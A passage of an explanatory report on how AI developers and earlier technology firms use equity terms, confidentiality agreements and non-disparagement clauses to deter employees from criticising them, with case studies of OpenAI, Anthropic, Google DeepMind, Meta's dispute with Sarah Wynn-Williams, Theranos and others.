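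This evidence is suggestive but falls well short of proof. In a published reply, Sloan (2016) called it "largely circumstantial" and said further research was needed to rule out other explanations. One possibility is that fast-growing companies both grant more options and have more contented staff. The effect is also likely to be weaker for AI safety concerns, because exposing a fraud can destroy much of a company's value, while reports of a rushed safety test may barely affect its share price.

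Employee ownership may also lead other people to watch a company more closely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) describes research that found more attention to financial reporting quality at companies that give ordinary staff substantial equity. That attention could make up for some of the silence about fraud, but it would do little for safety, since people who check a company's accounts have no particular reason to ask how it tested its models.

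### Pay that has not vested

Current employees have more to lose than people who have left. Suppose our researcher still works at the company and has another $1 million of equity to earn over the next few years. If she thinks a public complaint has a one-in-four chance of getting her fired, her expected loss is $250,000, slightly more than in the forfeiture example. The company needs no special clause, because everyone accepts that people who leave lose their unvested equity. Anthropic's unvested stock units alone were worth about $16 million per employee at the offer price.

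Retention bonuses, which pay people for staying until a set date, have the same effect over a shorter period. A researcher who finds a problem with a model in January and is due a large bonus in March has a strong reason to wait, and by March the company may have released it. Many companies also grant new equity every year, so an employee almost always stands to lose money by speaking out.

Agency theory is the part of economics that studies how employers get staff to serve their interests without watching everything they do. It suggests that deferred pay should keep an employee quiet, because she loses it if she displeases the company. But the theory also implies that deferred pay gives her a stake in the company's long-term health, so she may want to stop any wrongdoing before it grows.

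In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared managers who held restricted stock with managers whose stock had no restrictions. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report wrongdoing when large rewards for whistleblowing were available, but could discourage them when they weren't. Most AI staff probably can't expect large rewards, because American regulators pay them mainly for information about financial wrongdoing.

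The type of company seems to matter too. Scheetz (2021), in *Restricted Stock is on the Rise*, found that when their stock would vest further in the future, people were more willing to report at public companies but less willing at private ones. This may be because deferred equity does more to silence people who depend on the company for a chance to sell, though other differences between public and private employers could also explain it.

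Scheetz, Wall and Wilson tested the decision problem more directly in a working paper, *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*. They gave 211 participants a scenario in which their options would vest either soon or much later, and were either valuable or worthless at the current share price. Participants whose options were about to vest were more willing to report when the options were valuable. If people weighed only their potential losses, those with valuable options about to vest would be the least willing to report, because they have the most to lose.

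Part of the explanation may be that some participants expected to sell their stock before reporting the fraud, which would leave them with little to lose. Half of those who held stock options said they would sell their stock if they could on discovering the fraud, which would be illegal insider trading. These experiments measured what people said they would do about an imaginary fraud, so they are weak evidence about researchers with millions of dollars at stake. But they still give reason to doubt that unvested equity always keeps people quiet.

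### When money makes people freer to speak

An employee who has already sold her shares can afford to leave and say what she thinks. She can pay a lawyer, live without a salary for years and turn down jobs that depend on a good reference. So the high pay that gives employees more to lose by speaking can also make it possible for them to speak later.

Suppose the employee in the example has sold half of her $2 million of equity and kept the cash. Her expected cost of speaking falls from $240,000 to $140,000. Adjusted for her caution about large losses, it falls much further, from about $494,000 to $178,000, because the company can no longer take most of what she owns. This assumes that the company's clawback terms don't cover the proceeds of past sales. If they do, the company would still have to sue her to get the money.

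The best evidence that a financial cushion matters comes from much lower-paid work. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The increases also led to more recorded violations and penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. Unemployment benefits are tiny compared with an AI researcher's equity, but the study shows that people report more safety problems when they have less to fear from losing their jobs.

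Founders and early employees have usually had more chances to sell shares, while a new recruit may have student debt and a grant that is worth a lot only on paper. The people with the most financial freedom to speak may therefore have left before the company built its latest models.

### How a stock market listing changes the pressure

A public listing does most to weaken the company's control over share sales, because the company can no longer punish a former employee by excluding her from a tender offer. Lock-ups still delay sales, but they release shares on a timetable, regardless of what the holder has said in public. OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer, since its listing is now expected next year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Reset to Zero*.

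The threat of forfeiture is weaker once employees have moved shares to their own brokerage accounts, because the company then has to go to court, as LKQ did. The threat remains nearly at full strength for unvested equity.

Shared ownership could either strengthen or weaken the pressure on employees to stay silent. They can see the share price every minute, and a colleague's criticism may appear to cost them money the same afternoon. But they can also sell shares and spread their savings across other investments, so that a fall in the price matters less to them. Normal price swings also make it hard to blame a fall on any one critic. Anthropic's shares lost about a fifth of their opening price within their first week.

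Listing on the stock market also gives many employees their first real chance to become financially independent of the company. But insider trading law limits that chance for the people with the most to reveal. A researcher who knows of a hidden safety failure serious enough to move the share price can't lawfully sell until the failure is public. Unless she sold earlier, she will still own the shares when she decides whether to speak.

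## What have Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies asked for?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both asked staff to promise not to criticise them, though no public evidence shows that either company threatened anyone's vested equity. Anthropic mostly asked for the promise when people left, in return for severance pay. DeepMind put it in the contracts that researchers in Britain signed when they joined, and the clause caused a public dispute in autumn 2026.

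### Anthropic's severance agreements

At the end of June 2024, about five weeks after Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, a member of an online forum popular with AI safety researchers accused Anthropic of using similar agreements. The member claimed to know, from private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the agreement.

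The writer thought Anthropic's agreements were similarly bad for public discussion, but did not accuse the company of withholding vested equity. An Anthropic employee who refused to sign would have lost only the severance, not equity she had already earned. But the writer had a point about public discussion, because outsiders could not know about a concealed agreement at either company.

The accusation was hard to check because the writer would not estimate how many people had signed or say whether the source had broken a contract by talking. Several Anthropic staff replied on the forum, including one current employee who had just reread their contract and found no such clause, and another who said they would refuse to sign one. Their replies were weak evidence, since current staff at OpenAI hadn't seen their company's exit papers either. A person who had left Anthropic in June 2023 said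 the company had never offered them such an agreement. This was more useful, but it described only one departure.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then confirmed much of the story on the same forum. He wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, after the OpenAI scandal but before the accusation, because using them routinely conflicted with its mission.

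McCandlish also told people who had already signed that they were free to say so, and expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about this. Anthropic promised not to enforce the old clauses against anyone who raised concerns about safety. This was not a full release, because a former employee who wanted to criticise the company's pricing or its treatment of staff could not be sure that the promise covered her. One former employee reported that Anthropic had since released him from his entire agreement, which he described as concealed, but he did not know whether it would do the same for others.

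In October 2024, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the public document that sets out how it handles dangerous models, not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause it still offers must allow people to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

The commitment rules out the kind of secrecy alleged in June 2024, but it still lets Anthropic pay for silence on other subjects. What employees can say therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety concern. A researcher who objects to a military contract may well think she is raising one, and the company's lawyers may disagree. Anthropic can also revise its policy alone, but it would need the other party's consent to change a signed contract.

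### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

Some researchers at DeepMind's London headquarters have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. Many had to accept the clause to get the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). The clause attracted little public attention until October 2026, when a departing engineer deliberately broke it.

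Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that routes power more efficiently through the electrical grid. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. In April 2026 Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. The next day she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human" in the face of military work.

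Other AI researchers had recently quit because they feared future systems might turn against humanity. Liguori objected to contracts that Google was already publicly known to have signed. She criticised the company without revealing a secret when she told Ette Media that she was "so disgusted by Google" (*'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026).

She also told Ette Media that Google's own people and an outside consultancy had warned the company that Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations. A company might argue that its NDA covers such advice, although newspapers had already reported on similar warnings.

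Liguori also told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google, and that she had decided to disregard the restriction, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). She released the contract so that others could read the clause. She knew she was taking a legal risk, but argued to Ette Media that the limits employees perceive differ from the real ones.

Her colleagues will be watching to see whether she was right. None of the coverage up to 1 December mentions legal action against her. By the rule of succession, seeing one critic go unpunished modestly lowers a colleague's estimate of the risk of punishment, from one half to one third. Google could still act, since the clause has no end date.

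### The protest inside DeepMind

A second DeepMind researcher also resigned in October over military work. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that the two departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts for the same clause, and several found it. People who had to look it up had probably not considered it when deciding what to say in public, so before October it may have silenced fewer people than its wording suggests, but those who found it then had a new reason to be careful.

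Employees set up an internal group to discuss what the clause meant for them, and dozens took part. Some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post revealed the dispute on 3 November. It had read one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

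That is good evidence that the clause exists, especially as Google took its existence for granted in its replies. It is much weaker evidence of how many people are under the clause, and Google has not disclosed a number. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that about 1,200 people work at the London office, so the dozens who joined the discussion were a small share of the staff, though the clause may also worry some who did not join.

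One of the Post's sources argued that "the public wants to know and deserves to know" about AI because it is so consequential and is changing so fast. The source added that people often learn about harms only because employees speak out.

Deleting the clause would give the public only part of what this employee wants. It is a non-disparagement clause, although The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls it an NDA. Even without that clause, DeepMind's researchers would still owe Google confidentiality. They could say that Google was wrong in 2025 to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons, but could not publish internal documents about the decision.

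### Google's replies

A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the clause to people who have left. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new employees to remove the part that continued after they left. The company also pointed to its internal channels for reporting concerns, and the spokesperson said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

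Staff still want Google to change the contracts they have already signed, and they have several good reasons.

Google's assurance about former employees is not a contract term, and reports of it differ. Radar Digital reports that Google does not apply the clause to people who have left, while The A.V. Club reports that Google does not plan to enforce it. Either version could be true and Google could still enforce the clause later, because practices can change and plans are not binding. A lifelong clause may also outlast the executive who gave the assurance by decades.

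Current employees get even less from it. If Google promises only to leave former staff alone, a researcher has to resign, losing her salary and unvested shares, before she can safely criticise the company. The change for new hires has the same limit. Google said the new contract drops the restriction after employment, so new hires presumably still can't criticise the company while they work there.

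The changes also leave colleagues with different rights, and the stricter terms can fall on those with more years of inside knowledge. A researcher who joined in 2023 has a contract that bans her from criticising Google for life, while someone who joins the same team today can criticise it from the day he leaves.

An employee quoted by the Post said of the old clauses, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." This doesn't quite follow, because companies often leave old wording in contracts through inertia. But if Google really doesn't intend to use the clause against former staff, it would lose little by releasing them from it in writing. OpenAI did this for most of its former employees in 2024 with a short memo.

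The financial pressure on DeepMind's employees is much lower than it was on OpenAI's. None of the coverage links DeepMind's clause to employees' shares in Alphabet, so Google would have to sue a critic to enforce it. In the earlier example of an ordinary clause, a 5% chance of a lawsuit meant an expected cost of $12,500. If the executive's assurance cut that chance to 1%, the expected cost would fall to $2,500. Only a release from the clause would bring it to zero. Even a 1% chance of a lawsuit may still deter someone who has little to gain personally from speaking.

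British law also protects some disclosures in the public interest, including those by former workers, but it does not protect all public criticism. A researcher may need to pay a lawyer to find out whether her remarks would qualify.

### What has changed since the protest

On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that DeepMind was looking to amend the lifelong clauses in existing contracts, and she credited Liguori's campaign. Her article gives no date or draft wording for the change and doesn't quote Google, so the change is likely but not yet certain. Google could delete the clauses, end them when employment ends, or keep them and add an exception for safety concerns. A safety exception might not have helped Liguori, whose complaint was about military customers.

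DeepMind's staff have unusual bargaining power. Google would struggle to replace them, and Steinhorn writes that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because the company worries about losing researchers. The London staff will soon vote on forming a union, and employees told her that the bad publicity may have made management more cautious about opposing it.

The union's organisers mainly want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that could help a government kill civilians indiscriminately. DeepMind argues that, legally, staff may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. If that is correct, Google would not have to bargain over the non-disparagement clause either, though it could choose to.

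Liguori told Steinhorn that, based on her own research, no other leading AI company has such a restrictive non-disparagement clause. She may be right about current contracts, but most of them are private, and she is campaigning against this clause. The clause was less unusual a few years ago. OpenAI's release also had no end date, and Anthropic has admitted that some of its employment contracts outside the United States once contained non-disparagement terms.

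### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral

The evidence on other AI developers is more scattered, and most of it is about parent companies' general terms, which may differ from the agreements their AI researchers sign.

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose stock rules gave it strong powers over employees while it was private. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that SpaceX could exclude current and former staff from its share sales if it decided that they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or had broken its written policies. It could also buy back the shares of someone it had fired for cause at a price of zero. Neither rule mentions criticism. But if a company's written policies tell staff not to speak to journalists, a rule about breaking policy can punish an interview. SpaceX wrote these terms before it acquired xAI, and its stock market listing in June 2026 has made the power over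 share sales much less important.

When Meta cut 11,000 jobs in late 2022, it offered severance pay in return for signing separation agreements with non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. More than 7,000 people in the United States signed. In 2024 a judge at the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that protects workers' right to organise, found the terms unlawfully broad. Meta has also enforced a similar clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a book critical of the company.

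In 2022 Microsoft announced that its American settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment or retaliation, or a breach of pay law. A warning about an unsafe AI model would usually fall outside these categories.

An employer can also silence current staff without a special clause, because employees who want to keep their jobs will often obey a direct instruction, whatever their contracts allow. In late 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that he could get around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft used in its own products. He published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. CNBC reported that Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did. He later wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer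 protection agency, and made that letter public.

Mistral, the French developer, is subject to the European Union's whistleblowing rules. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, and no contract can waive the rights the rules give whistleblowers. The rules protect certain reports of lawbreaking, but they don't stop a company from asking staff to keep other criticism to themselves.

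### Who has published a whistleblowing policy?

A whistleblowing policy sets out where staff can report a concern, who will investigate it and how the company will protect them from retaliation. If the company publishes the policy, outsiders can compare it with the agreements employees have signed. Prospective employees can also read it before accepting an offer, when they have the most power to negotiate.

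OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, five months after the scandal over its exit papers. The policy describes internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. Other companies may have published theirs since then.

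Even a good policy of this kind would have been of limited use to Liguori, because these policies mostly deal with reports to managers and regulators, and she wanted to persuade the public. Google's internal channels have the same limit. She told Ette Media that before she resigned she had tried to raise her concerns with executives, without success.

The table compares the terms with the clearest public record.

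| Agreement | When signed | What it restricts | How long | Hidden? | Tied to equity? | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit papers, to May 2024 | On leaving | Criticism, confidential information | No end date | Yes | Yes, all vested units | Dropped from standard papers; most former staff released |
| Anthropic severance agreements, to mid-2024 | On leaving | Criticism | No end date, according to the accuser | In some cases | No | Removed from standard papers; not enforced against safety concerns |
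| Anthropic contracts in some countries outside the US, to mid-2024 | On joining | Criticism | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No | As above |
| Google DeepMind, older UK contracts | On joining | Criticism | For life | None reported | None reported | Still in force on paper; Google says it does not apply them to former staff and is reportedly looking to amend them |
| Google DeepMind, new UK contracts | On joining | Criticism | Apparently only during employment | None reported | None reported | In use for new hires |

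## How did earlier technology companies use the same tools?

AI companies took most of their contract terms from older technology firms. In 2011 Skype and Zynga used equity to pressure staff, and SpaceX later wrote rules that let it bar people from share sales. Google, Theranos, Pinterest and Meta relied on confidentiality or non-disparagement terms. These companies mostly used either equity or speech restrictions, not both, and some of the equity terms had nothing to do with speech.

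### Skype's buyback of vested shares

In May 2011 Microsoft agreed to buy Skype, the internet calling company, for $8.5 billion. Yee Lee, a manager who had left Skype after about a year, expected to profit from his vested options. He found they were worth nothing to him and explained why in a widely read blog post that June.

One dense sentence in Lee's option agreement referred to a second document, which allowed Skype to buy back a departing employee's shares at the price he had paid for them, even if his options had vested. Suppose an employee leaves with 10,000 vested options that let her buy shares at $10 each, and the shares are now worth $30. Normally she would pay $100,000 for shares worth $300,000. Under Skype's terms, the company could then buy those shares back for $100,000, and she would lose the $200,000 gain.

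Skype's owners wanted to keep staff until they sold the business. The private equity firm Silver Lake had led the group that bought most of Skype from eBay in 2009. Private equity owners often put such terms in managers' contracts, but the terms were rare at Silicon Valley start-ups, which is why the case caused so much anger. A Skype spokesman said that the company had included the clause to retain good people and that Lee had chosen to leave.

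Under the buyback, employees who left lost just as much if they stayed silent, so Lee had no gain left to protect when he published his post. At OpenAI, by contrast, former employees kept their units only while they kept their promises. But both companies put the important rule in a secondary document that new employees were unlikely to study.

### Zynga's demand for unvested stock

Zynga, which made the Facebook game *FarmVille*, was preparing to go public when its chief executive, Mark Pincus, and other managers decided they had given some early employees too much stock. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2011 that the company had told several of them to give back part of their unvested stock or lose their jobs. Zynga wanted the shares for new recruits. Pincus defended the approach, telling staff it was part of running the company on merit.

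Suppose Zynga asked an employee with 100,000 unvested shares to return 60,000. If she agrees and stays until the rest vest, she keeps 40,000 shares, worth $400,000 at the $10 price Zynga set for its IPO that December. If she refuses and Zynga fires her, she loses all 100,000. Accepting even a very bad offer can therefore leave her better off than refusing.

Zynga used the threat of dismissal to get shares from its employees, but any employer with a lot of unvested equity outstanding could use the same threat to silence a critic. This is because most American employees work "at will", meaning that the company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. Zynga's demand was unusual mainly because the company said openly what it wanted in return for letting people stay.

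### SpaceX's control over share sales

SpaceX was private for 24 years and typically organised a tender offer twice a year. Its stock rules, which TechCrunch obtained in 2024, covered dishonesty and policy violations, but they also let SpaceX buy back vested shares from anyone who left, within six months of their departure.

Buying back shares when employees leave keeps them in the hands of current staff, and a company has a fair reason to take equity from someone who stole from it. But TechCrunch's sources said SpaceX's terms had a chilling effect on staff, which is understandable because the company itself decided what counted as misconduct.

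SpaceX had also shown that it could treat criticism as misconduct. In June 2022 it fired several employees who had helped to write and circulate an open letter criticising the public behaviour of its chief executive, Elon Musk. The firings were not based on the stock rules, but a colleague who knew about the rules and the firings had good reason to think that she could lose her shares as well as her job over an open letter.

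SpaceX's equity terms were the closest of the older terms to OpenAI's. Both companies could make vested equity hard or impossible to sell and kept wide discretion over who could take part in share sales. SpaceX's reported rules, though, penalised broad categories of misconduct and did not require departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company.

### Google and the meaning of "confidential"

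An NDA can restrict a lot of speech if it defines confidential information broadly enough. A Google product manager made this argument in December 2016, when he sued the company in San Francisco as John Doe. Google's agreement defined confidential information as almost anything about its business that was not generally known. He alleged that Google's rules and training discouraged staff from writing, even to colleagues or the company's own lawyers, that a product might be illegal. He also alleged that employees needed Google's approval to write a novel about working at a Silicon Valley technology company.

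Google called the suit baseless. It said its rules protected business information and left employees free to discuss their working conditions and raise concerns.

Doe sued under a California law that lets a worker seek penalties on behalf of the state for breaches that affect all of an employer's staff. Doe and two other workers who joined the case argued that the rules unlawfully limited competition, whistleblowing and free speech. An employee who can't describe her work, for instance, will struggle to interview for her next job.

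The trial judge dismissed most of these claims because he thought they belonged before the federal labour board. In September 2020 the California Court of Appeal revived them, ruling that the state's courts could hear them. It did not decide whether Google's rules were illegal.

In 2023 Google agreed to pay $27 million to settle the case, which covered about 100,000 people, or roughly $270 each before lawyers' fees and the state's share. That was a trivial sum for a company of Google's size. The case had taken seven years, a long time for employees to wait to learn whether they may speak. The appeal ruling probably mattered more than the money, because it showed that staff could challenge a confidentiality policy in the state's courts without first breaking it.

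Google's power came from the fear of dismissal and from a definition of confidential information so broad that employees could not tell what it covered. The suit did not involve anyone's equity. An AI researcher with an ordinary NDA faces the same uncertainty about what is confidential, because the schedule of a safety test, or a colleague's doubts about it, could easily count as information about the business that is not generally known.

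### Theranos and trade secrets

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz, a young researcher there, saw its machines fail quality checks and thought the company was hiding how unreliable they were. In April 2014 he emailed his concerns to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. Her deputy sent a scathing reply, and Shultz resigned. He had already written under a false name to a public health laboratory in New York State, and in 2015 he became a confidential source for John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal.

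Theranos suspected Tyler Shultz of talking to a newspaper. That spring he went to discuss it at the home of his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the company's board. Two of the company's lawyers were waiting upstairs. They gave him legal papers and a letter accusing him of leaking trade secrets, and over the following weeks they pressed him to sign a sworn statement and identify the newspaper's other sources. He refused. Theranos never sued him, but his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

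That figure is twice the legal bill assumed in the earlier example of a researcher who breaks her promise, and Shultz incurred it without a lawsuit. Few employees in their early twenties could have resisted for so long without rich parents. His former colleague Erika Cheung also received a threatening letter and had no such backing, but she reported the laboratory to the federal regulator in September 2015.

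Both turned out to be right. Theranos withdrew two years of results from its own machines in 2016, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Theranos had real trade secrets, such as the design of its machines. It used the same agreements to protect data showing that the machines did not work, which patients and doctors badly needed. Safety information is often technical, so a company can nearly always argue that it is a trade secret. An AI developer could make the same argument about a test in which its model helped a user plan an attack. It would sometimes have a better case than Theranos did, since publishing the details could be dangerous.

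### Pinterest and the law that followed

Ifeoma Ozoma worked on public policy at Pinterest, the image-sharing company, and left in May 2020 after signing an exit agreement with a confidentiality term. The next month Pinterest posted a message in support of its Black employees. Ozoma and a former colleague, Aerica Shimizu Banks, responded on Twitter that the company had underpaid them and retaliated when they complained. Ozoma knew she was breaking her agreement. Pinterest at first insisted it had treated both women fairly, and it did not sue.

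Pinterest could have sued to recover her severance, but it had little to gain from taking money from a Black former employee for talking about racial discrimination, weeks after the murder of George Floyd. The chance that a company will act against a critic therefore depends partly on what she criticizes and when. A researcher who complains about an obscure fault in a safety test can't count on the same public sympathy.

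California already limited secrecy in settlements over sexual harassment and sex discrimination, but Ozoma noticed that someone who had suffered both racial and sex discrimination could safely discuss only the sex discrimination. She helped write and promote the Silenced No More Act, which extended the protection to other unlawful acts in the workplace and took effect in January 2022. She also launched the *Tech Worker Handbook*, a free guide for people thinking of speaking out. In November 2021, Pinterest agreed in a settlement with shareholders to release former employees from NDAs that stopped them from discussing discrimination.

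Microsoft followed on 8 June 2022 by announcing narrower settlement and separation agreements and an end to most of its non-compete clauses. It presented the changes as its own initiative, but a law with much the same effect came into force the next day in Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters. The announcement was most useful to Microsoft's staff in states without such a law.

The campaign significantly helped workers who had suffered discrimination or harassment. It did much less for people with concerns about a product, because a reckless decision about an AI model is often legal.

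### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta has gone further than any of these companies in enforcing a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, joined the company, then called Facebook, in 2011 and became director of global public policy. Facebook fired her on 24 August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later.

Much of what is public about the agreement comes from *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), the lawsuit she later filed against Meta, which gives her side but quotes the contract at length. She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products or her time there. This was broader than OpenAI's clause, which covered only remarks likely to harm the company's reputation. As at OpenAI, she also gave up any money she might receive from a government agency's case,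 and agreed to take disputes to private arbitration.

Meta told a court that Wynn-Williams had accepted a $780,000 payout with these terms, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she had no real choice. She was recovering from severe complications of childbirth and needed the company's health insurance for herself and two small children. She had also paid about $329,000 of work expenses herself, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and says Meta would not let her even apply for reimbursement unless she signed. She says Meta has repaid about $18,000.

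Equity mattered here too, though indirectly. She lost 13,167 unvested stock units when Meta fired her. They were worth about $2.2 million at the August 2017 share price, and she values them at about $8 million today. She would have lost them whether or not she signed, so Meta was not offering her own shares in return for her silence. But losing most of her expected wealth in one day made the severance much harder to turn down.

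*Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the former employee signed the clause when she joined the company. The timing matters because a person who signs after being fired gets something in return for the promise. This makes the contract look more like an ordinary bargain and is the main point in Meta's favour.

### The book and the order

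Wynn-Williams did not tell her story in public for more than seven years. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir in which she accused Facebook's leaders of sexual harassment, of helping the Chinese government with censorship tools, and of letting advertisers target teenagers who felt worthless. Meta says the book contains false claims.

Meta filed for arbitration on 7 March, four days before the American publication date. It asked an emergency arbitrator, who handles urgent requests before the main case begins, to stop both Wynn-Williams and her publisher. She missed the hearing on 11 March. She alleges that Meta sent notice only to an email address it knew she no longer used, and that it then found her working address on the day it won.

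The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, concluded that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reported. He could not stop the book, because the publisher, Macmillan, had never signed the severance agreement. But he barred Wynn-Williams from promoting it, repeating her criticisms, or making new ones "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". He also ordered her to retract earlier criticisms as far as she could.

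Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the ruling "affirms" that a "false and defamatory book should never have been published", according to Fortune (2025). He was wrong, because the order applied to true statements as well as false ones and, as Wynn-Williams points out, contained no findings about the book's contents. Meta has not sued her for defamation, where truth would be a defence. Its choice shows how useful non-disparagement clauses are to companies, which can use them to get an order within a week without proving that anything a critic wrote is untrue. It doesn't show that the book is accurate, since American defamation cases are slow and hard for prominent companies to win.

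The severance agreement also barred Meta from issuing critical statements about Wynn-Williams. Two days before the order, Stone had posted that the company fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior". Wynn-Williams says this broke the agreement. Whether or not an arbitrator agrees, Meta's promise gave her little practical protection, because by the time she could have enforced it, the order barred her from responding.

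The order failed to suppress *Careless People*, which became a number one bestseller. It did much more to silence the author, who has turned down hundreds of invitations to discuss the book.

### What a breach could cost her

Meta is asking the arbitrator for $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, along with other damages and her earnings from book sales linked to the breaches. No arbitrator had awarded any of this when she sued. At that rate, she would owe $800,000 for sixteen critical remarks, more than the $780,000 payout. Because the sum is fixed, Meta also doesn't have to prove how much money each remark cost it.

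In March 2026 Meta asked for a separate penalty of $1,500 each time Wynn-Williams broke the arbitrator's order. She had been speaking at British events about artificial intelligence and digital warfare, and says she never mentioned Meta or the book. Meta complained that other people mentioned them or held up copies of the book. One of its lawyers had gone to an event and taken photographs.

The arbitrator now in charge of the case had confirmed that she could speak on such subjects. But in April he added that she had probably broken the order if she chose to appear at events where she knew, or should have known, that her presence was likely to encourage sales. That could cover almost any public event for a bestselling author. At the Hay literary festival in Wales on 31 May, she sat silently on stage through a panel discussion. Twelve days later, Meta asked for further sanctions, partly because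 the other two panellists had criticised the company.

A departing employee who reads an ordinary clause would not expect her silence on a stage to be used as evidence against her. The dispute shows how vague terms can come to cover more than people expect. If an arbitrator forbids someone to "promote" a book and declines to define the word, she has to guess what is allowed, and each wrong guess may cost her money.

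### The lawsuit and the position in late 2026

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in Northern California on 25 June 2026, asking a judge to declare the order and the severance agreement invalid (Ortutay, 2026). She sought faster relief the same day by filing a *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026).

Wynn-Williams argues, in part, that Meta had publicly given up such clauses. In 2022 she worked with Ozoma on a shareholder resolution asking the company to commit to California's new law. Meta's board replied that the company did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them "from discussing workplace conduct". She says she relied on this when she agreed to publish. But the statement was about employment agreements, and the board did not explicitly promise to release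 people from severance agreements they had signed years before. DeepMind's staff face a similar difficulty with Google's assurances about its old contracts.

She also has political support. She testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, days after the emergency arbitrator had suggested that she could not talk informally with legislators. In July 2026 the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg objecting to the company's "retaliatory arbitration", according to his office's *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026).

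Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report of 27 November, said the interim order from March 2025 still bound her, although the arbitrator had planned a full hearing for October. Meta had obtained the emergency order in five days, and it had by then been in force for more than twenty months.

### Her argument about AI insiders

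Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell Lecture at London's Southbank Centre on 26 November 2026, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. She couldn't discuss her own case, so she talked about contracts in general and AI in particular. She argued that parliaments, the press and the courts are outside the companies, while the "people who know are on the inside." She said the technology industry has "learned to buy silence by contract", and that the public now depends on the people the industry has silenced for warnings about its most dangerous product.

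She told an audience of nearly a thousand that she was scared even to be speaking, according to *Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026). She welcomed the British government's plan to restrict NDAs that cover up crimes and harassment, but wanted it to apply to existing agreements and to go much further. "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak," she said.

Meta repeated that *Careless People* contains false claims and called her lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies. The company questioned her motives and accuracy but did not address her argument about AI, which does not depend on the book being accurate.

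Wynn-Williams's own case supports the argument fairly well. Meta enforced a promise seven and a half years after she made it, long after she had left the industry's inner circle. A researcher leaving an AI company today would know things of far more immediate importance. But she goes too far when she asks for a ban on NDAs. She is bound by a non-disparagement clause, and a law against those clauses would have let her publish her opinions and much of her personal story. A ban on all NDAs would also let a departing engineer publish a model's source code or its security details.

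### What OpenAI put together

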